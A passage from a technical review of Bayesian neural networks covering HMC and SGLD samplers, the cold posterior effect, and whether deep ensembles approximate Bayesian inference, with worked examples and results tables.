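A frictionless particle conserves its total energy, −f(w) + ½‖m‖², so with perfect simulation the exponent would be zero, and HMC would accept every proposal. Finite steps introduce an error, and the accept-or-reject step corrects for it. Suppose a single weight has a standard Gaussian posterior, and the particle starts at w = 1 with m = 0.5. One leapfrog step with Δ = 0.5 takes it to w = 1.125 and m = −0.03. The energy rises from 0.625 to 0.633, so HMC accepts the move with probability 0.99.

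If the particle travels only a short way, successive draws resemble each other. Izmailov and colleagues simulated each trajectory for a time of πα/2, where α is the standard deviation of the prior. For a Gaussian with that standard deviation, this is a quarter of an oscillation, after which the position depends only on the random momentum and no longer on the starting point. The posterior of a network isn't that Gaussian, but most weights had a posterior spread close to the prior's. With a prior variance of 1/5, the trajectory lasts 0.702 units of time. At a step size of 0.00001, each draw takes 70,248 leapfrog steps, and every step needs a gradient over the whole training set. Larger steps would require fewer gradients, but in a short test, making the step size ten times larger reduced the average acceptance probability from 72% to 22%.

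### Stochastic-gradient samplers and their bias

Cheaper samplers estimate the gradient from a small batch of examples. The simplest, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011, adds Gaussian noise to an ordinary training step:

$$w \leftarrow w + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\,\hat{g} + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\eta$$

Here ĝ is the batch estimate of the gradient of f, scaled up to the full dataset, ε is the step size, and η is a vector of standard Gaussian noise. A variant called SGHMC adds momentum. Neither method has an accept-or-reject step, because that would require computing the posterior density on all the data, which would cancel most of the computation saved by using batches.

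Without that step, two errors remain in the draws. The steps have a finite size, and the batch gradient has noise of its own on top of the noise that the sampler adds on purpose. For a single weight whose true posterior variance is 1, and batch noise with variance s², the chain settles at a variance of

$$\frac{1 + \epsilon s^2/4}{1 - \epsilon/4}$$

With s² = 5 and ε = 0.4 this is 1.67, so the draws spread much too widely. With ε = 0.04 it is 1.06, but the chain moves far more slowly. Izmailov and colleagues expect the bias to have the same direction in real networks.

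Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, reduced both errors. Their sampler rescales the steps for each layer and varies the step size in cycles, recording a draw only at the end of a cycle, when steps are small. On artificial data and networks with ten units per layer, stochastic-gradient samplers agreed closely with HMC. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, argue that dropping the accept-or-reject step is usually the right choice in large networks too. A strict test would reject nearly every proposal and leave few distinct draws. A poor starting point and too few draws also typically cause larger errors than the step size does.

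### The CIFAR-10 experiment

To make the posterior well defined, Izmailov and colleagues replaced batch normalisation in their network, ResNet-20-FRN, with filter response normalisation (FRN). Batch normalisation makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch, while FRN treats each image separately. They also left out data augmentation, the usual practice of training on randomly flipped and shifted copies of the images, because it has no clean interpretation as a likelihood. Of the 50,000 training images, they used 40,960, which divide evenly among 512 TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning.

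Three chains each discarded their first 50 draws and kept the next 240. All 870 draws took about 61 million passes through the training data, compared with 500 passes for one ordinary network. Each draw took roughly an hour.

The paper compares other methods with HMC on two measures. Agreement is the share of test images where both methods predict the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over images. If one method outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the other (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), they agree on the class and have a total variation of 0.2. The last two columns below use CIFAR-10-C, which applies 16 kinds of corruption to the test images at five intensities.

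| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| Single network (SGD) | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 78.0% |
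| SGHMC | 89.4% | 92.0% | 0.109 | 78.2% | 79.0% |
| SGHMC, cyclical steps | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 80.9% |
| SGHMC, cyclical and rescaled steps | 87.5% | 91.0% | 0.111 | 73.4% | 79.7% |

In the HMC row, agreement and total variation compare one chain with the other two combined.

The deep ensemble came about as close to HMC as SGLD did, and much closer than mean-field variational inference, even though only variational inference, of the ensemble and itself, explicitly approximates the posterior. In Izmailov and colleagues' table for CIFAR-10, the ensemble's total variation from HMC is 0.115, slightly worse than 0.110 for SGLD and 0.109 for SGHMC, although they write that the ensemble beat both. The table does support their claim that the ensemble agreed with HMC more often than either method on corrupted images.

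HMC also had the best accuracy and test log-likelihood on CIFAR-100 and on IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. On CIFAR-10, though, the ensemble and variational inference were the best calibrated, and HMC was somewhat underconfident. The experiment measures what averaging adds when every method has the same data, but it doesn't produce the best available classifier. The single ResNet-20 that Wenzel and colleagues trained with augmentation on all 50,000 images reached 92.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.6% for HMC.

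Individual HMC draws could be badly overconfident. On some test images, the probability of the true class ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1 across draws, while the average remained reasonable. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that this is why results changed little over a wide range of prior variances. A wide prior makes extreme outputs more likely, but draws that are extreme in different directions average to a moderate probability. The shape of the prior also mattered little. On IMDB, accuracy was 86.6% with a Gaussian prior, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9% with a heavier-tailed logistic prior.

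For out-of-distribution detection, the researchers used the confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10 to pick out images from two other datasets. ODIN and the Mahalanobis method are specialised detectors. The scores are AUROC values.

| Unfamiliar images | HMC | Deep ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.882 |
| SVHN | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.967 | 0.991 |

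HMC and the ensemble performed almost equally on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble the training data. HMC did better than the ensemble on images of house numbers, but both specialised detectors did far better than HMC.

The ranking reversed on corrupted images. HMC's accuracy fell to 70.9%, no better than one ordinary network and six points below the ensemble. Later work traced this failure to the standard prior. Among the SGHMC variants, the two with cyclical steps agreed with HMC most often on these images and were the least accurate. A method's success on corrupted data is therefore poor evidence that it approximates the posterior well.

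Other researchers have compared approximate methods against the public HMC samples. Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander (2022), in *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles*, report that ensembles of dropout networks come closer to HMC than plain deep ensembles do. The dropout ensembles also behave more like HMC under distribution shift, where this is no advantage.

### How far to trust the reference

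All these comparisons assume that the chains represent the posterior. Nobody can prove that a chain has converged, because it may have missed a region that holds most of the probability. Researchers can check whether chains from different starting points give the same results, usually with the R-hat statistic.

To compute R-hat for some quantity, such as one weight or one predicted probability, take its average in each of the M chains. Let V be the variance of those averages, and W the average variance within a chain. For long chains, the version that Izmailov and colleagues use is approximately

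$$\hat{R} \approx 1 + \frac{M+1}{M}\cdot\frac{V}{W}$$

If all chains explore the same distribution, V is close to zero and R-hat is close to 1. If each chain is stuck in its own region, V is large relative to W.

R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. It was also below 1.1 for most individual weights, but very large for some, so the chains were sampling different distributions over weights. Given the symmetries described earlier, this difference need not affect predictions. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that a single chain can find functions about as diverse as those found by several chains. They think this strengthens the case for mode connectivity, since a chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated peaks. With the same total computation, two or three chains were only slightly better than one long chain.

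A threshold of 1.1 is lenient when predictions vary a lot within each chain. Suppose the three chains give "cat" average probabilities of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, and the draws within each chain have a standard deviation of 0.4. Then V is 0.01, W is 0.16 and R-hat is about 1.08. The image passes, even though the first and last chains would predict different classes in a two-class problem.

Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, counted disagreements of this kind in the published draws. All three chains predicted the same class on 90% of the CIFAR-10 test images, but on less than 60% of images under some corruptions. To see how much disagreement the limited number of draws could cause, they repeatedly resampled the first chain with replacement. The resampled chains agreed on more than 94% of images in every test set. The original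 chains therefore differed more than chance variation within one chain would explain, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that none of them explores the full posterior predictive.

The resampling treats the draws in a chain as independent. If neighbouring draws are correlated, the 94% is too high, and some of the disagreement may reflect short chains instead of unexplored regions. Either way, the reference is much less reliable on corrupted images than on clean ones. Even on clean images, one chain differs from the other two by a total variation of 0.074, about two-thirds of the ensemble's distance from HMC. The large gap between the ensemble and variational inference seems reliable, but I would not conclude much from the difference between 0.109 and 0.115.

 

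Sharma and colleagues also question whether a network needs a distribution over all its weights. With HMC on small regression problems, sampling more of the weights helped at first and then stopped helping, and on test inputs from a gap in the training data, sampling still more made predictions worse. Mean-field inference on CIFAR-10 showed a similar pattern in a much larger network. The NLL was 0.187 for a single network, 0.168 with a distribution over only the last block and the output layer, and 0.214 with a distribution over every weight.

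Sommer and Rügamer accept that samplers can't achieve convergence for large networks, but defend sampling on the quality of its predictions. They cite a stochastic-gradient sampler that Sommer helped develop, which starts its chains from ensemble members. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it reached a test log-likelihood of −0.26, compared with −0.30 for a deep ensemble. With a 22-million-weight vision transformer on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, the sampler scored −0.77 and the ensemble −0.99, with equal accuracy. These results make sampling look practical at moderate sizes, but they don't show that the draws match the posterior.

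### The cold posterior dispute

A year before the HMC study, Wenzel and colleagues had reported that the Bayesian posterior predicts worse than ordinary training. They sampled from a posterior with an adjustable temperature T:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \bigl(p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\bigr)^{1/T}$$

At temperature T = 1, the sampler targets the posterior given by Bayes' rule. At T = 0.1, it behaves as if every training example appeared ten times and the Gaussian prior had a tenth of its variance. As T approaches zero, the draws concentrate around the MAP solution. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, accuracy and NLL were much better below T = 0.1 than at T = 1, where the average of many networks did worse than a single network trained with SGD. A text classifier on IMDB did best between about T = 0.01 and T = 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues also found that many earlier papers had used cold posteriors, sometimes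 by accident.

This cold posterior effect means that something is wrong with the prior, the likelihood or the sampling, because T = 1 would give the best expected predictions if all three were right. Wenzel and colleagues largely ruled out the sampling, since the effect persisted at every batch size they tried and their sampler passed its diagnostics. They suspected the prior because networks drawn from it assigned most CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes. Changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect.

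#### Data augmentation

Izmailov and colleagues reran the CIFAR-10 experiment with Wenzel and colleagues' code, switching augmentation on and off.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | NLL, T = 1 | NLL, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
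| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling helped when augmentation was used and hurt when it was not, regardless of the type of normalisation. The sampler was the same throughout, so its bias cannot be the whole explanation. This is strong evidence that augmentation caused the effect on CIFAR-10. HMC on IMDB, which involves no augmentation, also had its best accuracy and log-likelihood at T = 1. The IMDB evidence is less clear, however, because Wenzel and colleagues had found a cold posterior effect there without augmentation. Izmailov and colleagues ran the same code with its default settings and got 85.5% accuracy at T = 1, compared with 81% in the original paper.

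Cooling did help HMC in one setting. On MNIST digits with strong added noise, a single HMC draw at T = 1 had around 20% accuracy, compared with about 60% for an SGD network. Lowering T to 0.001 closed the gap.

#### A misstated likelihood

Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, explain why augmentation would have this effect. In regression, a noise variance states how far to trust each observation. The softmax likelihood has no such setting. Suppose that, before seeing an image's label, every set of class probabilities is equally plausible. After one label, the expected probability of the labelled class is only 2/(K + 1), which is 18% with ten classes and 2% with 100. The labels in CIFAR are almost all correct, so this is far too cautious. Raising the likelihood to the power 1/T changes the expected probability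 to

$$\frac{1 + 1/T}{K + 1/T}$$

With ten classes, that is 55% at T = 0.1 and 92% at T = 0.01. A cold posterior can therefore represent the reliability of the labels more accurately.

Augmentation has the opposite effect. Training on random versions of an image averages the log-likelihood over those versions, so with ten versions each one counts as a tenth of a label. Under the same assumptions, the expected probability of the labelled class is then 10.9%, barely above chance. Real networks are more confident than this because they use the same weights for every image, which links their predictions, but they are still underconfident. Kapoor and colleagues replaced the softmax likelihood with one based on a Dirichlet distribution, which has an explicit setting for label noise. At T = 1, the new likelihood matched or beat cold posteriors, even with augmentation.

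Making the likelihood valid is not enough to remove the cold posterior effect. *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (2021) averaged the network's outputs over the augmented versions of each input, which gives a valid likelihood, but the effect remained.

#### Curated labels

Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, also blames the likelihood, but starts from how researchers build datasets. Suppose S people label each image, and the image enters the dataset only if they all agree. If one person would choose class y with probability p(y|x, w), all S choose it with probability

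$$p(y \mid x, w)^S$$

When S annotators all agree on a label, the likelihood is raised to the power S, as it would be at a temperature of 1/S. Ordinary training treats the label as if only one annotator had given it.

Aitchison tested the idea on Galaxy Zoo, a collection of galaxy images with about 50 labels each. Cooling helped much more on the images that labellers agreed about most than on a random selection. On CIFAR-10 images, cooling helped a lot when the network received one label per image, but hardly at all when it received about 50. The Galaxy Zoo comparison is more convincing, because the CIFAR-10 result would also fit Kapoor and colleagues' account. Fifty labels multiply the evidence from each image whether or not anyone curated the dataset.

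#### The dispute since 2021

Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, produced the cold posterior effect with artificial curation, data augmentation and a poor prior, each on its own. They found no effect in a real curated dataset, which counts against curation as a general explanation. They implicated the prior by training on subsets of different sizes, since a prior has more influence when data are scarce. They do not expect a single fix. The effect can also occur without sampling errors. Adlam and colleagues had found it in Gaussian process regression, where the posterior has an exact formula, when the model overestimated the noise.

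Recent papers disagree about how much of the effect remains unexplained. Sommer and Rügamer list it among the misconceptions that hold sampling back, and attribute much of it to augmentation and the choice of likelihood. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) treats it as an open question about both priors and inference, citing work from 2022 in which augmentation did not account for the effect in every model. *Priors Matter* (2025) found that lower temperatures went with better performance in Bayesian Q-learning, a method for learning to act by trial and error, though this result may not carry over to classification. It also cites a proof that, under certain conditions, the temperature stops affecting predictions once the dataset is large, but the proof is of little help in Q-learning, which begins with very little data.

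The HMC results show that Bayesian neural networks do not always need a cold posterior. However, every HMC run left out data augmentation, so the results do not establish how to handle augmented data. Most image classifiers use augmentation, and the highest accuracy in the augmentation experiment, 91.1%, came from combining it with a temperature of T = 0.1. Sampling with augmentation therefore still requires tuning the temperature on validation data or changing the likelihood.

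## Is a deep ensemble a form of Bayesian inference?

On CIFAR-10, a deep ensemble came closer to HMC's predictions than mean-field variational inference did, even though, of the two, only variational inference tries to approximate the posterior. Researchers disagree about whether this makes ensembles Bayesian, partly because they define the word differently. But some of the dispute concerns questions with definite answers, such as what an ensemble converges to as it gains members.

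### An ensemble as a set of point masses

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, treat even ordinary training as a crude form of Bayesian inference. It replaces the posterior with a point mass, a distribution that puts all its probability on one setting of the weights. An ensemble uses M point masses:

$$p(w \mid D) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \delta(w - w_m)$$

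Inserting this approximation into the posterior predictive integral gives exactly the ensemble's average prediction. In *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, Hoffmann and Elster (2021) derive the same result for regression by interpreting weight decay as a Gaussian prior. They call the approximation crude because it ignores the width of the posterior around each solution.

Wilson and Izmailov argue that the aim is an accurate posterior predictive, which does not require an accurate approximation of the posterior itself. A user can typically average only 10 to 100 networks, and several random draws from the posterior could be nearly identical functions. It is therefore better to pick networks that lie in regions of high posterior mass and predict differently. In *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2021), they add that all inference in deep networks is approximate, so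 they place methods on a spectrum, with ensembles often nearer the Bayesian end than variational inference or the Laplace approximation.

Their small-scale evidence comes from a regression problem with one input, where many HMC chains give a nearly exact posterior predictive distribution. Adding members quickly moved the ensemble's predictions towards it. Extra draws from a mean-field posterior hardly helped, and the mean-field predictions stayed far too confident between clusters of data. However, in a similar test by D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, the plain ensemble also missed the uncertainty between two clusters. Weight decay may explain some of the difference. Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, found that ordinary weight decay pulled all members towards the same solution on a toy problem, while members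 trained without it disagreed but overfit. How well an ensemble approximates the posterior predictive thus seems to depend on the task and the training settings.

Equal weighting is harder to defend. The posterior density depends on the loss summed over all training examples, so a small difference in average loss can make a large difference in density. If two members differ by only 0.001 in average loss on 50,000 examples, their log densities differ by 50, and one density is about 5 × 10²¹ times the other. A difference in the width of the two modes could offset this, but nothing in training ensures that it does. Wilson and Izmailov expect the members to deserve nearly equal weights because their losses are very similar, but similar losses don't guarantee this. Treating the ensemble as numerical integration doesn't justify equal weights either, since integration rules usually weight each point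 according to the region it represents.

### Selecting one model or combining several

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called ensembles non-Bayesian, relying on a distinction that Minka (2002) draws in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*. Minka was responding to a benchmark study by Pedro Domingos in which Bayesian averaging did worse than other ways of combining models. Bayesian averaging assumes that exactly one hypothesis generated all the data, and it spreads weight across hypotheses only because the data are too limited to identify which one. Minka calls this soft model selection. Model combination instead builds a new predictor that may be better than any of the models in it.

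In Minka's example, a point belongs to class "o" if it lies inside at least two of three overlapping circles. Each of three hypotheses assigns "o" to everything inside a different circle. None of them is true, but an equal vote among them is always right. As data arrive, Bayesian averaging gives more weight to the hypothesis that fits slightly better than the others and becomes less accurate.

Even a tiny difference in fit can make one hypothesis far more probable than another. Suppose two hypotheses have error rates of 20% and 19.99%, and each gives its predicted label a probability of 0.8. After 100,000 examples, the first has made about 10 more errors. Each extra error divides its relative likelihood by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the second hypothesis is 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as probable. Minka's remedy applies Bayes' rule to the voting weights. In the circles example, this converges to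 the equal vote.

Wilson and Izmailov reply that deep ensembles do not combine models in Minka's sense. All members have the same architecture and come from the hypothesis space that the Bayesian average uses. They argue that as data accumulate and the posterior concentrates on one solution, the members converge on it too. MC dropout's predictions do not converge in this way, because its random masks keep them varying however much data there are.

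McAfee and Barnes report results from climate ensembles that fit this reply. They trained three ensembles of 100 networks each on simulated records that began in 1850 and ended in 1949, 2024 or 2098. When tested on the period common to all three records, predictions varied less within the ensembles trained on longer records.

However, disagreement may not fall to zero as data grows. A learner might be able to represent only one circle at a time, with each of Minka's three circles at a separate local minimum of the loss. More data would make the best circle overwhelmingly probable, so the Bayesian average would settle on it. Training from random starts would still reach all three circles, and if the starts split evenly, the ensemble would keep the equal vote and classify every point correctly. The reply is more convincing for large networks, which can represent so many functions that their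 good solutions may all approach the true function.

### What an infinitely large ensemble converges to

Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, prove what happens as members are added. Let Q₀ be the distribution of the starting weights, and let Θᵢ be the basin of attraction of the minimum mᵢ, meaning all the starts from which training ends there. The members' end points then follow the distribution

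$$Q_\infty = \sum_i Q_0(\Theta_i)\,\delta_{m_i}$$

Each minimum counts in proportion to the share of starts that lead to it, regardless of its posterior mass.

The earlier posterior over one weight has probability 0.7 in a peak at −2 and 0.3 in a peak at +2, and the boundary between their basins is at about 0.06. With starting weights drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, 52% of the members end at the left peak. Moving the mean to 1 reduces that share to 17%, although the posterior is unchanged. Wrong shares can shift predictions considerably, as the earlier example showed, and training more members only brings the ensemble closer to the shares set by the starting distribution.

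The theorem assumes separate minima and smooth gradient descent without batch noise. Real networks have connected sets of solutions, but Wild and colleagues note that where training ends still depends on where it starts. They conclude that a deep ensemble is "not a Bayesian procedure in any commonly accepted sense".

Wilson and Izmailov accept that ensembles do not converge to the posterior, but object to judging them by that standard. Laplace and Gaussian variational methods do not converge to it either, however many draws a user takes. Full-batch MCMC does, but only with far more computation than is practical for a large network. They are right to object to a double standard, but ensembles still differ from variational inference. Variational inference maximises the ELBO, so a richer family of distributions can only improve the best available q. Ensemble training has no comparable objective,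 which is why *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* describes it as lacking a formal variational or sampling justification.

### Anchored ensembles

Several researchers have tried to supply that justification by changing how the members train. Pearce and colleagues give each member its own anchor, a random setting of the weights drawn from the prior. Weight decay then pulls the member towards its anchor aₘ instead of towards zero:

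$$L_m(w) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(y_n \mid x_n, w) + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert w - a_m\rVert^2, \qquad a_m \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The method is a form of randomised MAP sampling, which solves the training problem repeatedly with fresh noise added each time, so that the solutions spread out like draws from the posterior.

A Gaussian example with one weight shows how far this works. Suppose the prior variance is 1, and the data alone would place the weight at μ with variance 1/4. The posterior variance is 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2. Each member's solution is

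$$w_m = \frac{4\mu + a_m}{5}$$

The anchors have variance 1, so the solutions have variance 1/25 = 0.04, a fifth of the correct value. Raising the anchors' variance to 5 would fix this exactly, but choosing that number requires knowing in advance how tightly the data constrain the weight. Keeping the anchors' variance at 1 and adding noise to the data, so that μ has variance 1/4, also gives the solutions the correct variance, (16 × 1/4 + 1)/25 = 0.2. In linear regression, Gaussian noise on the training targets achieves this, but class labels have no obvious equivalent.

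Pearce and colleagues use the simple version for neural networks and accept that it generally underestimates the variance. Under their Gaussian assumptions, it is exact for weights that do not affect the training likelihood, since each solution then equals its anchor. It is also exact for weights that can compensate for each other perfectly. They argue that wide networks have many weights close to these two cases. On the Boston housing data, a regression benchmark, using wider networks and more of them brought the ensemble's predictions closer to those of a Gaussian process, which is the limit of an infinitely wide Bayesian network. A small gap remained with 40 networks of 1,024 units.

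For classification, they trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST and counted how often ensembles of five gave unfamiliar images a confidence of at least 90%.

| Penalty on the weights | Accuracy on clothing | Confident on CIFAR photographs | Confident on digits | Confident on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 30.1% | 10.4% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary weight decay | 87.8% | 11.5% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
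| Anchored | 88.0% | 6.5% | 4.1% | 0.6% |

The anchored ensemble was confident least often on all three kinds of image, but it was one percentage point less accurate than the ensemble without a penalty. On unfamiliar images closer to the training data, it was confident more often than the ensemble with ordinary weight decay (45% against 43%). These counts also do not show whether its probabilities were better on clothing.

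### Repulsion between members

D'Angelo and Fortuin let the members interact during training. Their method treats the members as samples from a distribution ρ and moves them in the direction that reduces KL(ρ‖posterior) fastest. A member at w then moves with velocity

$$\nabla \log p(w \mid D) - \nabla \log \rho(w)$$

The first term is ordinary training, and the second pushes the member away from places where others are crowded. The two cancel everywhere when ρ equals the posterior. Since ρ is unknown, the method estimates it from the members' positions with a kernel k, which is largest when two members coincide:

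$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \epsilon\left(\nabla \log p(w_i \mid D) - \frac{\sum_j \nabla_{w_i} k(w_i, w_j)}{\sum_j k(w_i, w_j)}\right), \qquad k(w_i,w_j) = e^{-\lVert w_i - w_j\rVert^2/h}$$

Suppose the posterior for one weight is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two ordinary members would both end at 0. With repulsion and h = 1, they settle at −0.52 and 0.52, where the pull towards the peak balances the push from the other member. Their standard deviation is 0.52, which is closer to 1 but still too small. D'Angelo and Fortuin prove convergence to the posterior only as the number of members goes to infinity. Five or ten members give a very poor density estimate in a space with millions of dimensions, so the proof offers little assurance about ensembles of practical size.

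Networks with distant weights can compute the same function, so a second version applies the repulsion to the members' outputs on a batch of training inputs. The table compares both versions with a plain ensemble. The unfamiliar images were MNIST digits for the Fashion-MNIST networks and SVHN house numbers for the CIFAR-10 networks.

| Training data | Ensemble | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | AUROC (entropy) |
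|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Plain | 91.1% | 0.129 | 0.012 | 0.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Repulsion between weights | 91.2% | 0.128 | 0.014 | 0.960 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Repulsion between outputs | 91.3% | 0.125 | 0.015 | 0.971 |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 85.6% | 0.277 | 0.049 | 0.843 |
| CIFAR-10 | Repulsion between weights | 85.9% | 0.276 | 0.053 | 0.838 |
| CIFAR-10 | Repulsion between outputs | 84.9% | 0.282 | 0.044 | 0.791 |

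Repulsion between ensemble members gives an ensemble a stronger claim to be Bayesian, but it did not reliably improve predictions. Repulsion between outputs improved results on Fashion-MNIST, except that ECE rose slightly. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy and made entropy clearly worse for detecting house numbers. Repulsion between weights changed little on either dataset.

### One objective for several methods

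Wild and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. They describe ensembles, Langevin sampling and variational inference as ways of minimising one objective over distributions Q of weights:

$$\int \ell(w)\, dQ(w) + \lambda\, D(Q, P)$$

Here ℓ is the training loss, P is a reference distribution such as the prior, and D measures how far Q is from P. With λ = 0, the objective does not penalize Q for concentrating on individual points. Gradient descent on a collection of networks then trains each network independently, which produces a deep ensemble.

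If ℓ is the negative log-likelihood, D is the KL divergence and λ = 1, the minimiser is the Bayesian posterior. The corresponding algorithm, which Wild and colleagues call a deep Langevin ensemble, adds Gaussian noise to every training step, as SGLD does, but keeps the end points of many runs instead of many points from one run. A third algorithm also penalises similarity between members, which makes them repel each other. It provably converges to the minimiser of its own objective, but because of the extra penalty, this minimiser is generally not the Bayesian posterior.

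Ordinary variational inference and the Langevin ensemble both target the Bayesian posterior, but variational inference usually cannot reach it because it restricts Q to a simple family. A deep ensemble can reach many modes, but it does not target the posterior because its objective lacks the necessary term.

Across eight regression datasets, the plain ensemble had the lowest NLL on three, the Langevin ensemble on three and the repulsive Langevin ensemble on two. Wild and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear winner to the small number of members. To illustrate this, they used each method to train 20 members from the same starting points on a loss with 2,000 minima. Sixteen members were alone in their basins, and all three methods left the members in almost the same places. Noise and repulsion moved members within a basin but did not move them to a better one.

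McAfee and Barnes conclude from these two papers that ensembles with convergence guarantees do not beat plain ones. This conclusion is slightly too strong given the gains on Fashion-MNIST, but it fits the CIFAR-10 and regression results.

### A prior learned from the data

All these arguments treat the prior as fixed. Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, drop that assumption and reach the opposite conclusion from Wild and colleagues. Empirical Bayes chooses the prior π that gives the observed data the highest marginal likelihood:

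$$p_\pi(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\, \pi(w)\, dw$$

This integral is an average of the likelihood, so it cannot exceed the likelihood's maximum, c\*. It equals c\* only if π puts all its probability on weights that achieve the maximum. If the choice of π is unrestricted, the best prior therefore ignores all other weights. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\pi(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,\pi(w)}{p_\pi(D)} = \frac{c^*\,\pi(w)}{c^*} = \pi(w)$$

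If M training runs all reach the maximum likelihood, a prior that puts probability 1/M on each solution is one of the best priors. Because the solutions have equal likelihood, the posterior is identical to this prior, and the posterior predictive is exactly the ensemble's average.

For example, suppose three settings of the weights have likelihoods of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.08. A uniform prior has a marginal likelihood of 0.06. Moving all the probability to the last two settings raises it to the maximum, 0.08, however the probability is split between them. A prior that puts everything on one of them is therefore also optimal, so the result gives a single maximum-likelihood network the same Bayesian status as an ensemble and cannot explain why ensembles predict better. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that the marginal likelihood does not identify which of the optimal priors gives the best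 uncertainty estimates, and suggest that more diverse priors might.

The equal weights also depend on every member reaching exactly the same maximum likelihood, which weight decay and early stopping usually prevent. If the likelihoods differ even slightly, Bayes' rule turns a uniform prior over the members into unequal posterior weights. With the gap of 0.001 in average loss from the earlier example, one member would get almost all the posterior probability.

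A more basic objection is that the method uses the data twice, first to choose the prior and then to update it. Suppose a coin lands heads three times in a row. A uniform prior over its bias predicts heads on the next toss with probability 4/5. The unrestricted empirical Bayes prior puts all its probability on a coin that always lands heads, so it predicts heads with certainty after three tosses. Empirical Bayes is less extreme when it fits only one or two numbers to the data, such as the variance of a Gaussian prior, because the prior then remains spread out and updating still changes it. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues cite several Bayesian networks that improved when a variance was learned this way. They also concede that their unrestricted prior may be too strong, since it makes Bayesian inference trivial. The derivation is correct, but it gives little reason to trust an ensemble's uncertainty.

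### Choices that depend on the answer

Log-likelihood on held-out data can show whether an ensemble is worth using, whether or not it is Bayesian. The question matters more when deciding how to improve the ensemble. If the goal is to approximate the posterior predictive, the natural next steps are to sample around each solution and weight the modes by their posterior mass. Someone who only wants good predictions can choose the weight decay, members and voting weights on validation data, even if the result no longer corresponds to any fixed prior. Learned voting weights help most when no single network describes the data well, as with Minka's circles.

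The goals of approximating exact Bayesian averaging and predicting accurately can also conflict. Wilson and Izmailov acknowledge that an ensemble can generalise better than exact Bayesian averaging when the test data differ somewhat from the training data, as HMC's poor accuracy on corrupted images illustrates. When an ensemble beats variational inference, it may be because the ensemble approximates Bayesian averaging more closely, so the result is not evidence against Bayesian averaging.

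If eight of ten networks choose the same class, that does not mean the class has a posterior probability of 80%, because the split depends partly on the networks' initial weights. Anyone who needs a probability for a decision should check the ensemble's averaged probabilities against labelled data.

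## Calibration on data like the training data

The confidence of an ensemble's averaged prediction is never higher than the mean confidence of its members. In the earlier three-member example, the members had confidences of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.80, with a mean of 0.77. They did not all choose the same class, and the ensemble's confidence was 0.55. Whether this drop improves calibration depends on how well calibrated the members were.

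### How disagreement lowers confidence

The average of two overconfident classifiers can be perfectly calibrated. Suppose two classifiers for a two-class problem always give their chosen class a probability of 0.9, but each is right only 80% of the time. They agree on 75% of inputs, where their average is also 0.9 and they are right 90% of the time. On the other 25%, one is right and the other is wrong, and their average gives each class a probability of 0.5.

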